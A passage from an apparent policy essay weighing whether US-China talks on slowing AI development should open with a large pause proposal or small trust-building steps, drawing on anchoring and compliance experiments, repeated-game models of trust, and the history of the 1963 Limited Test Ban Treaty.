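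The boldest argument for opening with a larger deal is that a proposal everyone calls impossible may become possible once a government makes it. The Center for American Progress argues that companies, scientists and other groups may ignore the idea of pacing until Washington or Beijing treats it as a real possibility. Governments' own reasons for not pausing also support this argument. On 8 September Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If his reason is sincere, a Chinese offer to pause would remove it, but someone has to ask China to find out whether it would make one.

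There are hints that China might consider a larger opening offer. The Center for American Progress quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI capabilities that could cause serious harm, and suggests that a working group find out what it means. But Gao Wen has put development first, and Reagan's offer on missiles in Europe became a treaty only after six years and a change of Soviet leader. American officials could raise the idea in private, where a refusal would do both governments less harm.

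### High opening offers in experiments

People who favour a large first demand sometimes also see it as a bargaining tactic, because the other side may then agree to more than it intended. Psychologists have found that this can work.

In *First Offers as Anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) had pairs of business students negotiate the price of a pharmaceutical plant, and assigned either the buyer or the seller to make the first offer. The pairs agreed on about $25 million on average when the seller opened, and about $20 million when the buyer did. The opening price also closely predicted the final price, with a correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. This effect is called anchoring. A high offer makes the buyer think of the plant's good equipment, and a low offer makes the seller think of its age, so each moves towards the number they heard. Orr and Guthrie (2006)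 pooled results from many such negotiations and found a lower but still substantial correlation of about 0.5.

However, the advantage of making the first offer disappeared in three of Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments. In one, they told the person receiving the offer to think about what the opponent could do if the talks failed. In the other two, that person thought about the opponent's limit or about their own target.

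In *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance*, Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students on a university campus to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, unpaid. Some students first heard a much larger request, to counsel a young offender for two hours a week for at least two years, and were asked about the zoo only after they refused. This is called the door-in-the-face technique because refusing the first request is likened to slamming a door in someone's face.

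Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, had already found that the opposite order, getting agreement to a small request before making a large one, could work. This is known as the foot-in-the-door technique. In one experiment, they telephoned housewives in California and asked them to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. Some of the women had answered a few questions about soap three days before. In a second experiment, the researchers asked residents to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. About two weeks earlier, they had asked some of these residents to display a tiny sign about safe driving.

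| Final request | What people had met first | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Take young offenders to the zoo | Nothing | 17% |
| | A description of the two-year job, but no request to do it | 25% |
| | A request to do the two-year job, which they refused | 50% |
| Let a team list household goods | Nothing | 22% |
| | A few questions about soap | 53% |
| Put a large sign on the lawn | Nothing | 17% |
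| | A request to display a tiny sign | 76% |

The groups were small, with 24 students in each row of the zoo experiment and 36 women in each row of the household one. Later reviews have found that both techniques work, but their average effects are much smaller than in these two experiments.

The two techniques seem to work for different reasons. Cialdini and colleagues think that dropping a big request looks like a concession, and that the listener feels obliged to make one in return. Their second experiment supports this. About 56 percent of students agreed to the smaller request when the same person made both, but only about 11 percent did when a different person made the second. Among students who heard only the small request, 32 percent agreed. Freedman and Fraser suggest that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as helpful, which would explain why many agreed to put up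 the large sign even though a different researcher asked.

### Why governments are different

A student on a campus path has a few seconds to decide and may feel mean about refusing twice, but a government has weeks, and staff to work out which concessions the country can accept. Chinese negotiators will have thought hard about their own targets and about what Washington will do if the talks fail. In the laboratory, thinking about these things cancelled the anchoring effect.

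The price experiment also guaranteed that a deal was possible, because the plant was worth more to the buyer than to the seller. A high opening offer could then shift the price within the range both sides would accept. But it can't create such a range, and nobody knows whether one exists for a training pause. Extreme offers can also break up talks that might have succeeded. *Starting High and Ending with Nothing* (Schweinsberg et al., 2012) found that such offers offended negotiators regardless of their power, but that those with little power were more likely to walk away.

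The door-in-the-face effect depends on the same person making both requests, and later studies found that it fades if much time passes between them. Diplomatic rounds are months apart, and the people making the largest demands of China don't speak for the American government. If Bessent proposed an exchange on testing, Chinese officials would have no reason to see it as a concession from Plan A, which he has never endorsed.

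Foot-in-the-door results, which would support starting small, transfer no better to US-China talks. In the experiment, the homeowner who agrees to a small sign is the same person who is later asked to put up a big one. He Lifeng's trade officials may be happy with an incident channel, but the security officials who would have to open a laboratory to inspectors have not agreed to anything, and they won't necessarily feel more cooperative because a colleague did.

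Publicity weakens the comparison further. Nobody outside the experiment knew which students had refused, but when a government rejects a proposal in public, its newspapers explain why the proposal was an insult, and a later change of mind looks like surrender. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect a large opening demand to work with China, although one could still succeed. The advocates' case has to rest on the danger itself and on terms that both governments could accept.

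### Terms that look like containment

The most serious criticism of Plan A concerns its terms. Kimmel thinks China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise, and that China is reluctant to offer the openness and restraint that arms control needs. China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind.

Plan A offers China much of what it would want, including time to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these concessions are the ones most likely to make Washington reject the deal. A version that kept a decisive American lead would win approval there more easily, but Beijing would see it as containment enforced by technology. On this view, auditors and chip registers don't resolve the main dispute, which is over which country will be ahead when the slowdown ends.

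Fear may change those limits. A government that expects uncontrolled AI within two years should care less about who would have come first. Plan A relies on this. In its story, several shocks convince Washington that events are out of control before the president makes the offer. If fear does have this effect, the plan's chances depend much more on what governments believe about AI than on the wording of the opening offer.

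Who proposes the deal also matters. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, democracies hold a commanding lead over China, and Anthropic recommends tighter controls on advanced computing to get there. That goal may help explain the hostile Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay. Brundage and Werner instead want American leaders to make clear that they do not intend to use AI to interfere in other countries, because if the Communist Party saw American AI as a threat to its survival, it might cut corners on safety or even go to war.

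A unilateral American pause, as Lifland proposes, would be far more reassuring than a speech. Theorists call such an act a costly signal, because a government only pretending to want restraint would not give up so much. That sacrifice also makes a pause unlikely, since American companies would lose months to China, and Trump has already dismissed the idea.

### Stating a distant goal and signing a near one

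Governments can name a large goal without making it a condition of the first agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use the existing dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. Similarly, the employees ask in their letter for the tools to slow down and leave the decision to use them for later.

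The two presidents might declare that they want to be able to slow AI development together if it becomes dangerous, and instruct a working group to study how each country could check on the other. At the same meeting they might sign something modest, such as an exchange of tests for biological risks. China would not have to accept any limit or open any laboratory yet. Those who want a large deal first mainly fear that a leader would present the exchange of tests as the whole solution, and a public goal would make that harder for either leader to do.

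Environmental treaties show that this approach can succeed or disappoint. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which promised cooperation and research but limited no chemicals. They also agreed to keep negotiating, aiming to adopt controls by 1987, and that year they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required deep cuts in the main chemicals that destroy ozone. The 1992 climate convention set a large goal, to keep greenhouse gases from reaching dangerous levels, but global emissions kept rising for decades. The ozone talks had other advantages besides a timetable. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and chemical companies could develop substitutes at a bearable cost, whereas nearly every industry depended on fossil fuels.

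AI is more like the climate case in that the companies that would have to slow down have no substitute to sell. A deadline and a specific task are therefore more valuable, since governments can easily sign a goal without them and then ignore it. Even the middle course would require something new of both governments, since neither the dialogue nor the incident channel commits them to discuss slowing AI down. Washington would have to admit that it might one day want to slow down, and Beijing would have to believe that the slowdown would bind American companies too.

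## Whether small steps build trust: theory and experiments

Supporters of small steps hope that keeping minor promises will build trust. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied the idea since about 1960, mostly with simple games in which two players choose whether to cooperate. The games leave out much of what makes diplomacy hard, but they are useful for working out when a kept promise is evidence of good intentions and when a dishonest partner would have kept it too.

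### Two games that look alike

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraining AI development and racing. The table gives invented values for what one country gains or loses.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries restrain themselves | 1 | 1 |
| It races while its rival holds back | 2 | 0 |
| It holds back while its rival races | −3 | −3 |
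| Both countries race | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the earlier example of a slowdown that each country was tempted to leave to the other. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0, although each would get 1 if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that has stopped, so its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Suppose that stopping, compared with racing, leaves a country 1 point better off if the rival also stops and 3 points worse off if the rival races. The country then needs to be at least 75 percent sure that the rival will stop, since a 75 percent chance of gaining 1 offsets a 25 percent chance of losing 3. Two countries that would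 both rather stop can still end up racing out of fear, as in the security dilemma, so good evidence about each other's intentions matters a great deal to them.

American officials have made statements that fit both games. When Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, he implied that the United States might pause if China did, which fits the assurance game. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" fits a country that would race even if its rival stopped. Chinese leaders have to guess which game describes American policy, and American leaders face the same problem with China.

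Repeated dealings can make cooperation more likely in a prisoner's dilemma. A country may hold back today so that its rival will hold back next year, provided that each would notice cheating and respond to it. That incentive disappears if one country expects to gain a lead so large that the other could no longer punish it. But expecting to deal with each other for a long time also makes it harder to agree on terms, because the longer a deal will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better ones.

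### Schelling's instalments

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for dividing a bargain into small steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to pay first. If they split the million into a series of small contributions, neither ever risks more than one of them. Each can stop when the other stops, and cheating over a small sum would lose the cheater the rest of the deal.

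Neither party has to be good-natured for this to work, as long as each stands to gain more from continuing than from cheating now. But a party with nothing more to gain has no selfish reason to take the last step. If both know which step is last, they have no selfish reason to take the one before it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first. The parties do better if they expect to go on to other business afterwards.

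Some bargains are also hard to divide. Half a million dollars is worth half as much as a million, but inspecting half of a country's data centres might be worth very little, because a country that wanted to cheat would train its model in the other half. The two governments could easily exchange tests for one risk at a time, but a cap on training would be harder to divide.

### A worked example

Cooperating in small steps limits the damage from trusting the wrong partner. We can use arithmetic to work out whether it also reveals who deserves trust.

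Everyone knows that side A is trustworthy. Side B is trustworthy with probability *p*, and a trustworthy B always keeps the deal. For a deal of size 1, each side gains 1 if both keep it. If an untrustworthy B cheats while A keeps the deal, B gains 2 and A loses 3. In every other case, both sides get 0.

If A has to accept the whole deal or nothing, its expected payoff is

```
p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3  =  4p − 3
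```

so A accepts only if *p* is at least 0.75.

Now the two sides split the deal into a first part of size *s* and a later part of size 1 − *s*. Both sides value gains from the later part half as much, because they have to wait for them. If B cheats on the first part, A cancels the later part.

An untrustworthy B can cheat at once and gain 2*s*. Or it can behave well at first, gain *s*, and cheat on the later part for 2(1 − *s*), which is worth half as much today, or 1 − *s*. Waiting therefore always yields a total of 1, so B cheats at once only if 2*s* is at least 1, meaning that the first part makes up at least half of the deal.

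A has the opposite worry, since a large first part exposes it to a large loss. If the first part would unmask every untrustworthy B, A expects

```
p × [s + (1 − s)/2]  −  (1 − p) × 3s
```

and accepts as long as this is not negative.

| Chance that B is trustworthy | Largest first part A accepts | Smallest first part that unmasks a cheat | Does a useful first step exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
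| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.50 | Yes |

At *p* = 0.7, A would refuse the whole deal but would accept a first part of up to about 0.64, so any first part from 0.5 to 0.64 works. At *p* = 0.5, A will risk only 0.2, and an untrustworthy B would rather wait than cheat over so little. The most A will risk equals the least an untrustworthy B will cheat over when *p* is two thirds. A first step that reveals whether B is trustworthy therefore saves the deal only if A's trust is between about 0.67 and 0.75, which is already almost enough for A to accept the whole deal.

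A might still try a smaller first part. If A plans to continue whenever B behaves well, every untrustworthy B will behave well and wait for the larger prize, so A learns nothing. If A plans to stop after the first part whatever happens, an untrustworthy B has no reason to wait and cheats at once. Good behaviour then proves that B is trustworthy, so A should continue after seeing it. Because neither plan is stable, both sides act partly at random in equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing its strategy. An untrustworthy B behaves well just often enough that, after seeing good behaviour, A is 75 percent sure B is trustworthy and expects to do equally well by continuing or stopping.

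At *p* = 0.7, nearly four in five untrustworthy partners pass the test, so passing it raises A's confidence only from 70 to 75 percent. A still gains on average from the first part, since most partners, trustworthy or not, keep it. At *p* = 0.5, A loses on average from even a tiny first part.

A first step can therefore be too small to show whether a government is cautious. The 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions is probably an example. A government that planned to automate everything short of the launch order could have signed it as readily as a cautious one.

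### Why some theorists are more hopeful

Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* presents an economic model in which two partners who are unsure of each other jointly decide how much to stake in each period, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. The best arrangements generally start small and grow, which lets trustworthy partners cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are at first. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) adds that starting small is the only equilibrium that survives a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate it.

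The worked example also becomes more hopeful with extra steps. Divide the deal into three equal parts, each worth half as much today as the one before, and keep *p* at 0.5, where no two-part deal worked. Out of 100 possible partners, 50 are untrustworthy. In equilibrium they drop out like this:

| Part of the deal | Partners remaining | A's confidence in each | Partners who cheat on this part |
|---|---|---|---|
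| First | 100 | 50% | 11 |
| Second | 89 | 56% | 22 |
| Third | 67 | 75% | 17 |

A gains on average from the first part and breaks even on the other two, so it is willing to begin. Dividing the deal into more parts would let A begin with even less trust, although the deal would take longer to complete. But most cheaters wait for the second or third part, so a successful first part raises A's confidence by only six percentage points.

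The political scientist Andrew Kydd concludes in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. That difference makes a costly signal, such as a unilateral pause, convincing. Expense alone is not enough, since a lavish summit costs an honest government as much as a dishonest one. Publishing a good method for detecting secret training runs would reveal more about a government's intentions, because a government planning such a run would have much more to lose by doing so.

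Governments can send such signals through parallel action as well as through treaties. A country that restricts its own laboratories for domestic reasons benefits regardless of what its rival does, so it may be able to send a signal that would be too risky as an international concession.

In a later version of Kydd's model, two states play two rounds, and neither knows whether the other is trustworthy. However deep the mistrust, the first-round stakes can be set low enough that a trustworthy state will risk cooperating, but high enough that an untrustworthy one would rather cheat than pretend to be trustworthy. The worked example is more pessimistic because B knows that A will keep its word, so B can pretend without risk. In Kydd's model, a state that pretends may be facing another untrustworthy state, so it could be exploited in the first round and may have no one to exploit in the second.

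Kydd's model is more realistic for two rivals, since neither Washington nor Beijing assumes the other is honest. But many early steps on AI carry almost no risk for a government acting in bad faith. If it attends a dialogue and the other side is insincere too, it loses only a few hours. The worked example may be the better guide to such steps.

### Osgood's unilateral initiatives

These models assume that the two sides can at least agree on a first step. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, wanted a way to begin when they were too suspicious even for that. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed a strategy called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One country would start alone and follow rules roughly like these:

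1. It declares in public that it means to reduce tension.
2. It announces each conciliatory step in advance and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing.
3. It carries out the step on schedule, where the rival can see it, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
4. It continues for some time even without a response.
5. It keeps enough military strength to defend itself, and answers any attempt to exploit it firmly but in proportion.
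6. It takes larger risks as the rival reciprocates.

A rival can easily dismiss a single concession as a trick or a sign of weakness. Osgood thought a series of steps, each announced and then carried out, would be much harder to explain away. President John F. Kennedy's initiatives towards the Soviet Union in 1963 resembled Osgood's plan, GRIT. Under tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the rival's last move, two suspicious countries can go on punishing each other indefinitely. GRIT avoids this weakness.

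The United States might announce that, for six months, it would tell China before American companies released any AI model with strong hacking abilities, and invite China to take a step in return. Such a promise would be awkward in Washington but would hardly endanger the country. This low risk makes GRIT attractive, but it is also a problem, because a step safe enough for a cautious government to take alone may also be safe for an insincere one. Osgood's answer was to keep raising the risk, with the early steps creating an opportunity for more convincing ones.

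Another psychologist, Svenn Lindskold, tested parts of GRIT with colleagues in the 1970s and 1980s. Participants typically played a prisoner's dilemma many times against an opponent they believed was another person, but the experimenters controlled the opponent's moves. Some opponents announced that they would cooperate and then did so. Others copied the participant's last move, or cooperated without explanation. Participants generally cooperated more with the opponent that followed GRIT, partly because its announcements were honest.

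These studies support Osgood's view that people respond to conciliation. They are weaker evidence that people can tell when conciliation is sincere, because the experimenters had made the GRIT opponent sincere. Testing that would require some players who had a reason to fake it.

### Testing the middle-sized step

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, ran that kind of test at Purdue University. They wanted to settle a dispute between Kydd and offensive realists, who hold that states can hardly ever be confident of each other's intentions and have to assume the worst. Offensive realists argue that if a signal is safe enough for a well-meaning state to send, a hostile state can safely send it too.

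The 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, played in random pairs. The computer secretly gave each player either trustworthy incentives, which made mutual cooperation the most profitable outcome, or untrustworthy ones, which made exploitation more profitable. Players knew whether the chance that their partner was trustworthy was one in three, one in two or two in three. They played two rounds for money, with first-round stakes ranging from a fifth of the second round's to twice as much. Between rounds, each player guessed which incentives their partner had.

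Cooperation in a low-stakes first round was weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 percent when it was worth twice the second. But they were much less willing to cooperate when the first-round stakes were that high. Pairs of trustworthy players therefore did best when the first round had a moderate value, as Kydd's theory predicts.

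Even in the experiment's most successful setting, where the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second, just over 40 percent of trustworthy pairs cooperated in the second round, averaged over all levels of trust. At the highest level of trust, the figure peaked at 54 percent. When only one player in three was trustworthy, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Low trust was a serious obstacle in the laboratory, although Kydd had argued that it need not prevent reassurance.

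Much of the failure came from excessive suspicion. In situations where cooperating in the first round was the better bet, trustworthy players refused 43 percent of the time. In one such situation, a cooperative first move led to average earnings of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for an uncooperative one. The players who refused also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65 percent of the time compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated.

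Officials may reason more carefully than students, but they also have years of grievances to remember and careers to protect. They are more likely to suffer for wrongly trusting a rival than for wrongly suspecting one. Yoder and Haynes treat their results as a first test under favourable conditions, so expecting governments to do much better would be optimistic.

### How small is too small?

In an earlier experiment, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006, *Building rational cooperation*) varied the size of the first step more finely. They had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin play 20 two-round games each, every game with a new partner. In each round, a player could either take some points or give the partner three times as many. Taking always earned the player more points, so each round was a prisoner's dilemma. The total at stake over the two rounds was the same in every game, but how it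 was split between the rounds varied.

| Share of the stakes in the second round | Players who cooperated in the first round | Players who cooperated in the second round | Average joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Joint earnings could range from 20, if both players always took, to 60, if both always gave. Pairs earned the most when the second round was worth about one and a half to two times the first. When the first round was very small, most players were generous in it and then selfish in the larger second round, and pairs earned less than with equal rounds.

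In games where both rounds were worth something, both players cooperated in the first round 232 times, but only 26 of those pairs did so again in the second. Starting small raised earnings mainly by getting people to cooperate at the beginning, and it produced little lasting trust.

The players knew that the second round was the last, so they had a strong incentive to act selfishly in it. Governments usually expect to deal with each other again, but a government that believed it was about to win the AI race for good would have much the same incentive as a player in a final round.

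Starting small may work better when people choose it for themselves. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) let players divide the stakes between the two rounds. The players found the most profitable division, and they gained more from it than players did when the experimenters imposed it. Proposing a modest but meaningful first step may itself be a mild signal of good intentions.

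### Groups that raise the stakes slowly

The result most favorable to gradual methods comes from a game with no reward for cheating. In July 2010, economists recruited 256 people, mostly students, for an experiment at Renmin University in Beijing. Participants played in groups of four for 12 rounds. Every round, each player had 20 points and chose whether to put a fixed stake into a joint project. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone refused, those who had contributed lost their stake.

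In this four-player assurance game, nobody could profit by letting the others pay, so the only reason to refuse was fear that someone else would refuse.

Some groups faced the full stake, usually 14 points, from the start. Others played for 2 points for six rounds and then jumped to the full stake. For a third set, the stake rose by 2 points a round until it reached 14. Each set had 18 groups. In the seventh round, the first in which all the groups faced the full stake, 67 percent of the gradual groups succeeded, compared with 33 percent of those that had jumped from 2 points and 17 percent of those that had started at the full stake. The differences had barely changed by the last round.

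The groups that jumped to a higher stake are the most relevant to the AI talks. About 70 percent of them had been succeeding at 2 points, but six rounds of easy success did not prepare them for a stake seven times as large. If governments are at all similar, several years of exchanging views would not prepare them well for a sudden proposal to cap AI training, and they would need intermediate steps first.

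Failure was also hard to reverse. A group that failed in one round succeeded in the next less than 20 percent of the time, and often never. This is a reason not to open with a demand that will probably fail, at least where both sides would like to cooperate and the main obstacle is distrust.

After the 12 rounds, the economists mixed the participants into new groups. In the first round with strangers, 86 percent of people from the gradual version were willing to pay, against 74 percent of everyone else. When the strangers let them down, the difference disappeared within a round. The confidence they had built up was mostly in particular partners, and diplomats may find something similar when a new administration replaces the officials they knew.

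Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident resembles this game, because both governments gain from using the same definition and neither gains by secretly using another. A cap on training is different if either government would want to break it while the other complies.

### Why a good record may prove little

If the United States and China kept every promise they made on AI for the next five years, that would not necessarily mean they were ready for something more ambitious. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*

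Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had noticed that governments usually comply with treaties, even though violations are seldom punished. Those scholars inferred that punishment was largely unnecessary, and that better information, technical help and ways of settling disputes would do more good. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high, but point out that governments choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they will find easy to keep. High compliance may therefore reflect how little the treaties require.

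"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) measures the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs little enforcement because a country gains almost nothing by cheating on it. As an agreement gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of keeping it, so the penalty for cheating has to grow too.

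In their example, two countries each begin with tariffs of 100 percent and punish cheating by raising tariffs again for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if the punishment lasts for two periods. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the largest cut that can hold is about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but deeper cuts need longer punishments.

International rules on oil pollution from tankers are a practical example. From 1954 to 1978, they limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but ships released between three and 30 times the legal amount. Governments then changed the rules to require separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied, even though the tanks were expensive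 and took up cargo space.

Downs and colleagues regard even the Montreal Protocol as fairly shallow. They cite research suggesting that its early cuts were mostly ones that polluters were already prepared to make. If so, the protocol is a less encouraging precedent for AI, since companies are not preparing to slow down voluntarily.

Depth is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what governments would have done without a treaty. Some cases also fit the theory poorly. The last US-Soviet arms treaties made deep cuts with little formal enforcement, which Downs and colleagues attribute to the collapse of the Soviet system. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have increased cooperation more than enforcement has. A frightening AI accident could presumably have the same effect by making both governments want limits they now resist.

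Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may start with shallow agreements that need little enforcement, but they dispute that governments can go on to deeper ones with as little.

The incident channel could help distinguish a shallow commitment from a deeper one. Agreeing to have a channel required very little of either government. But a government that wanted to hide its failures would not use the channel to report an accident that the other side had not noticed. A report about something already in the newspapers would reveal much less. Each government would therefore learn more from the other's first unprompted report of an embarrassing accident than it did from the agreement to set up the channel.

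### What small steps can do without trust

Some benefits of a small agreement, such as shared tests and definitions, do not depend on either government learning the other's intentions. A hotline is also useful between governments that deeply distrust each other, as long as they answer each other's calls.

A channel may also keep misunderstandings from lasting. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones can trap the two sides in conflict. If Beijing privately mistook an American accident for an attack, a phone call would at least let the Americans learn of the mistake.

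Small steps can also reduce the harm from misjudging a partner. In the worked example, A needs to be 75 percent sure of B because it would lose 3 if B cheated. Suppose that earlier technical work lets A notice cheating sooner and cuts the loss to 1. A would then accept the whole deal at 50 percent, with its opinion of B unchanged. By comparison, when A began at 70 percent, a successful but very small first step raised its confidence by only five percentage points. Joint work on counting chips or detecting large training runs could therefore do more for a later agreement than a gesture of goodwill, even if both governments remained as suspicious as they are now.

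## Whether small US-Soviet agreements led to larger ones

The United States and the Soviet Union provide the longest record of rivals who began with small agreements. In 1963 they set up a hotline and banned some nuclear tests. Over the next 24 years they agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, to cap their long-range missiles, and finally to destroy a class of missiles in front of each other's inspectors. But this order does not prove that each agreement made the next possible, because fear of war, spy satellites and the growth of the Soviet arsenal could explain much of the sequence.

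### Seven inspections or three

The first goal was a ban on all nuclear tests. By the mid-1950s people in many countries feared fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions in the open air. In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on such a ban, and all three soon stopped testing while they negotiated.

The two sides had prepared with the kind of joint technical work that some people now recommend for AI. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But a small earthquake and a small underground explosion can look alike on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the site of suspicious tremors. The Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies.

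Bad data made the dispute worse. US Air Force analysts greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and their work was so secret that the mistake went uncorrected for years. Washington usually demanded 20 inspections a year, which were supposed to cover a fifth of the unexplained tremors, so overcounting earthquakes made more inspections seem necessary.

Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, Kennedy's letters and an April 1963 newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), record how the numbers changed.

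| Date | Yearly inspections Washington wanted | Yearly inspections Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (reportedly 30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawal |
| July 1963 | Still wanted for a full ban | None |

The Soviet offer of December 1962 rested partly on a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter, and the Soviets came away believing Washington would accept two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had talked his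 colleagues into three inspections and then looked foolish when the Americans asked for more.

The two sides had not agreed on what an inspection was, even though seven and three seemed close and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963) describes the American proposal. A team of 20 to 28 people, including about 14 American and British experts, would search up to 500 square kilometres, fly low over the ground and perhaps drill. The host country could keep them out of a sensitive military site. The Soviet delegation would not discuss these details until the Americans had accepted its number.

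Khrushchev's underlying reason for refusing may have been to hide Soviet weakness. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If so, a compromise on five inspections would probably have failed too, because a single good inspection could have exposed that weakness.

### A ban that needed no inspectors

Negotiators could avoid the problem by leaving out underground tests, because other countries can detect explosions in the air, under water or in space from a distance. President Dwight Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one covering all three environments in August 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963.

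On 15 July 1963 the American envoy Averell Harriman and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev in Moscow. Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. Harriman and Hailsham put on record that they still preferred a full test ban but would accept a limited one "as a first step", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The three governments initialled the text ten days later and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

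The treaty did real good because the three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France and China, which refused to sign, continued for years. A later US government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have killed more than 11,000 people in the United States.

The treaty did much worse as a first step towards a full test ban. Its preamble committed the three governments to keep negotiating until they had ended all tests, so it combined a modest agreement with a large public goal. A full ban did not open for signature until 1996, 33 years later. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and it has never come into force.

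Testing meanwhile moved underground and increased. The United States had carried out 300 tests by the end of 1962 and carried out another 683 between 1964 and 1992. The Soviet Union had carried out 221 by the end of 1962 and carried out another 494 between 1964 and 1990. In the seven years after 1963, the United States averaged 45 tests a year, nearly twice its average for 1951 to 1958.

Part of the reason was that Kennedy won support for the treaty in Washington with promises that made the larger agreement harder to reach. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. They supported it on condition that underground testing continued and that the country improved its ability to detect foreign tests. Officials began preparing a series of larger underground explosions in the same month the treaty was signed, according to the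 Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Khrushchev had ruled out a full ban just before the July 1963 treaty, so the treaty did not take the place of one. It probably weakened the pressure for one afterwards, though, because fallout had brought ordinary people into the campaign against testing, and underground tests in Nevada gave them much less to fear. Some officials kept pursuing a full ban. In a 1978 letter published by the National Security Archive, President Jimmy Carter's secretary of state and arms control director called it central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but Carter's talks with Moscow ended without a treaty.

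The agreements of the 1960s and 1970s also did not stop the arsenals from growing. The American figures below come from declassified Pentagon counts, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 28,100 | 4,200 | 47 | 0 |
| 1968 | 29,600 | 9,400 | 56 | 17 |
| 1972 | 26,500 | 14,500 | 27 | 24 |
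| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,000 | 22 | 19 |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,000 | 14 | 24 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 | 14 | 0 |
| 1990 | 21,400 | 33,000 | 8 | 1 |

The American nuclear arsenal peaked in 1967 and then slowly shrank, mostly because the Pentagon retired old short-range and air-defence weapons. The Soviet arsenal grew more than ninefold in 23 years. Both might have been larger still without the agreements, but the first steps of 1963 did not lead quickly to disarmament.

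### Did it take the Cuban Missile Crisis?

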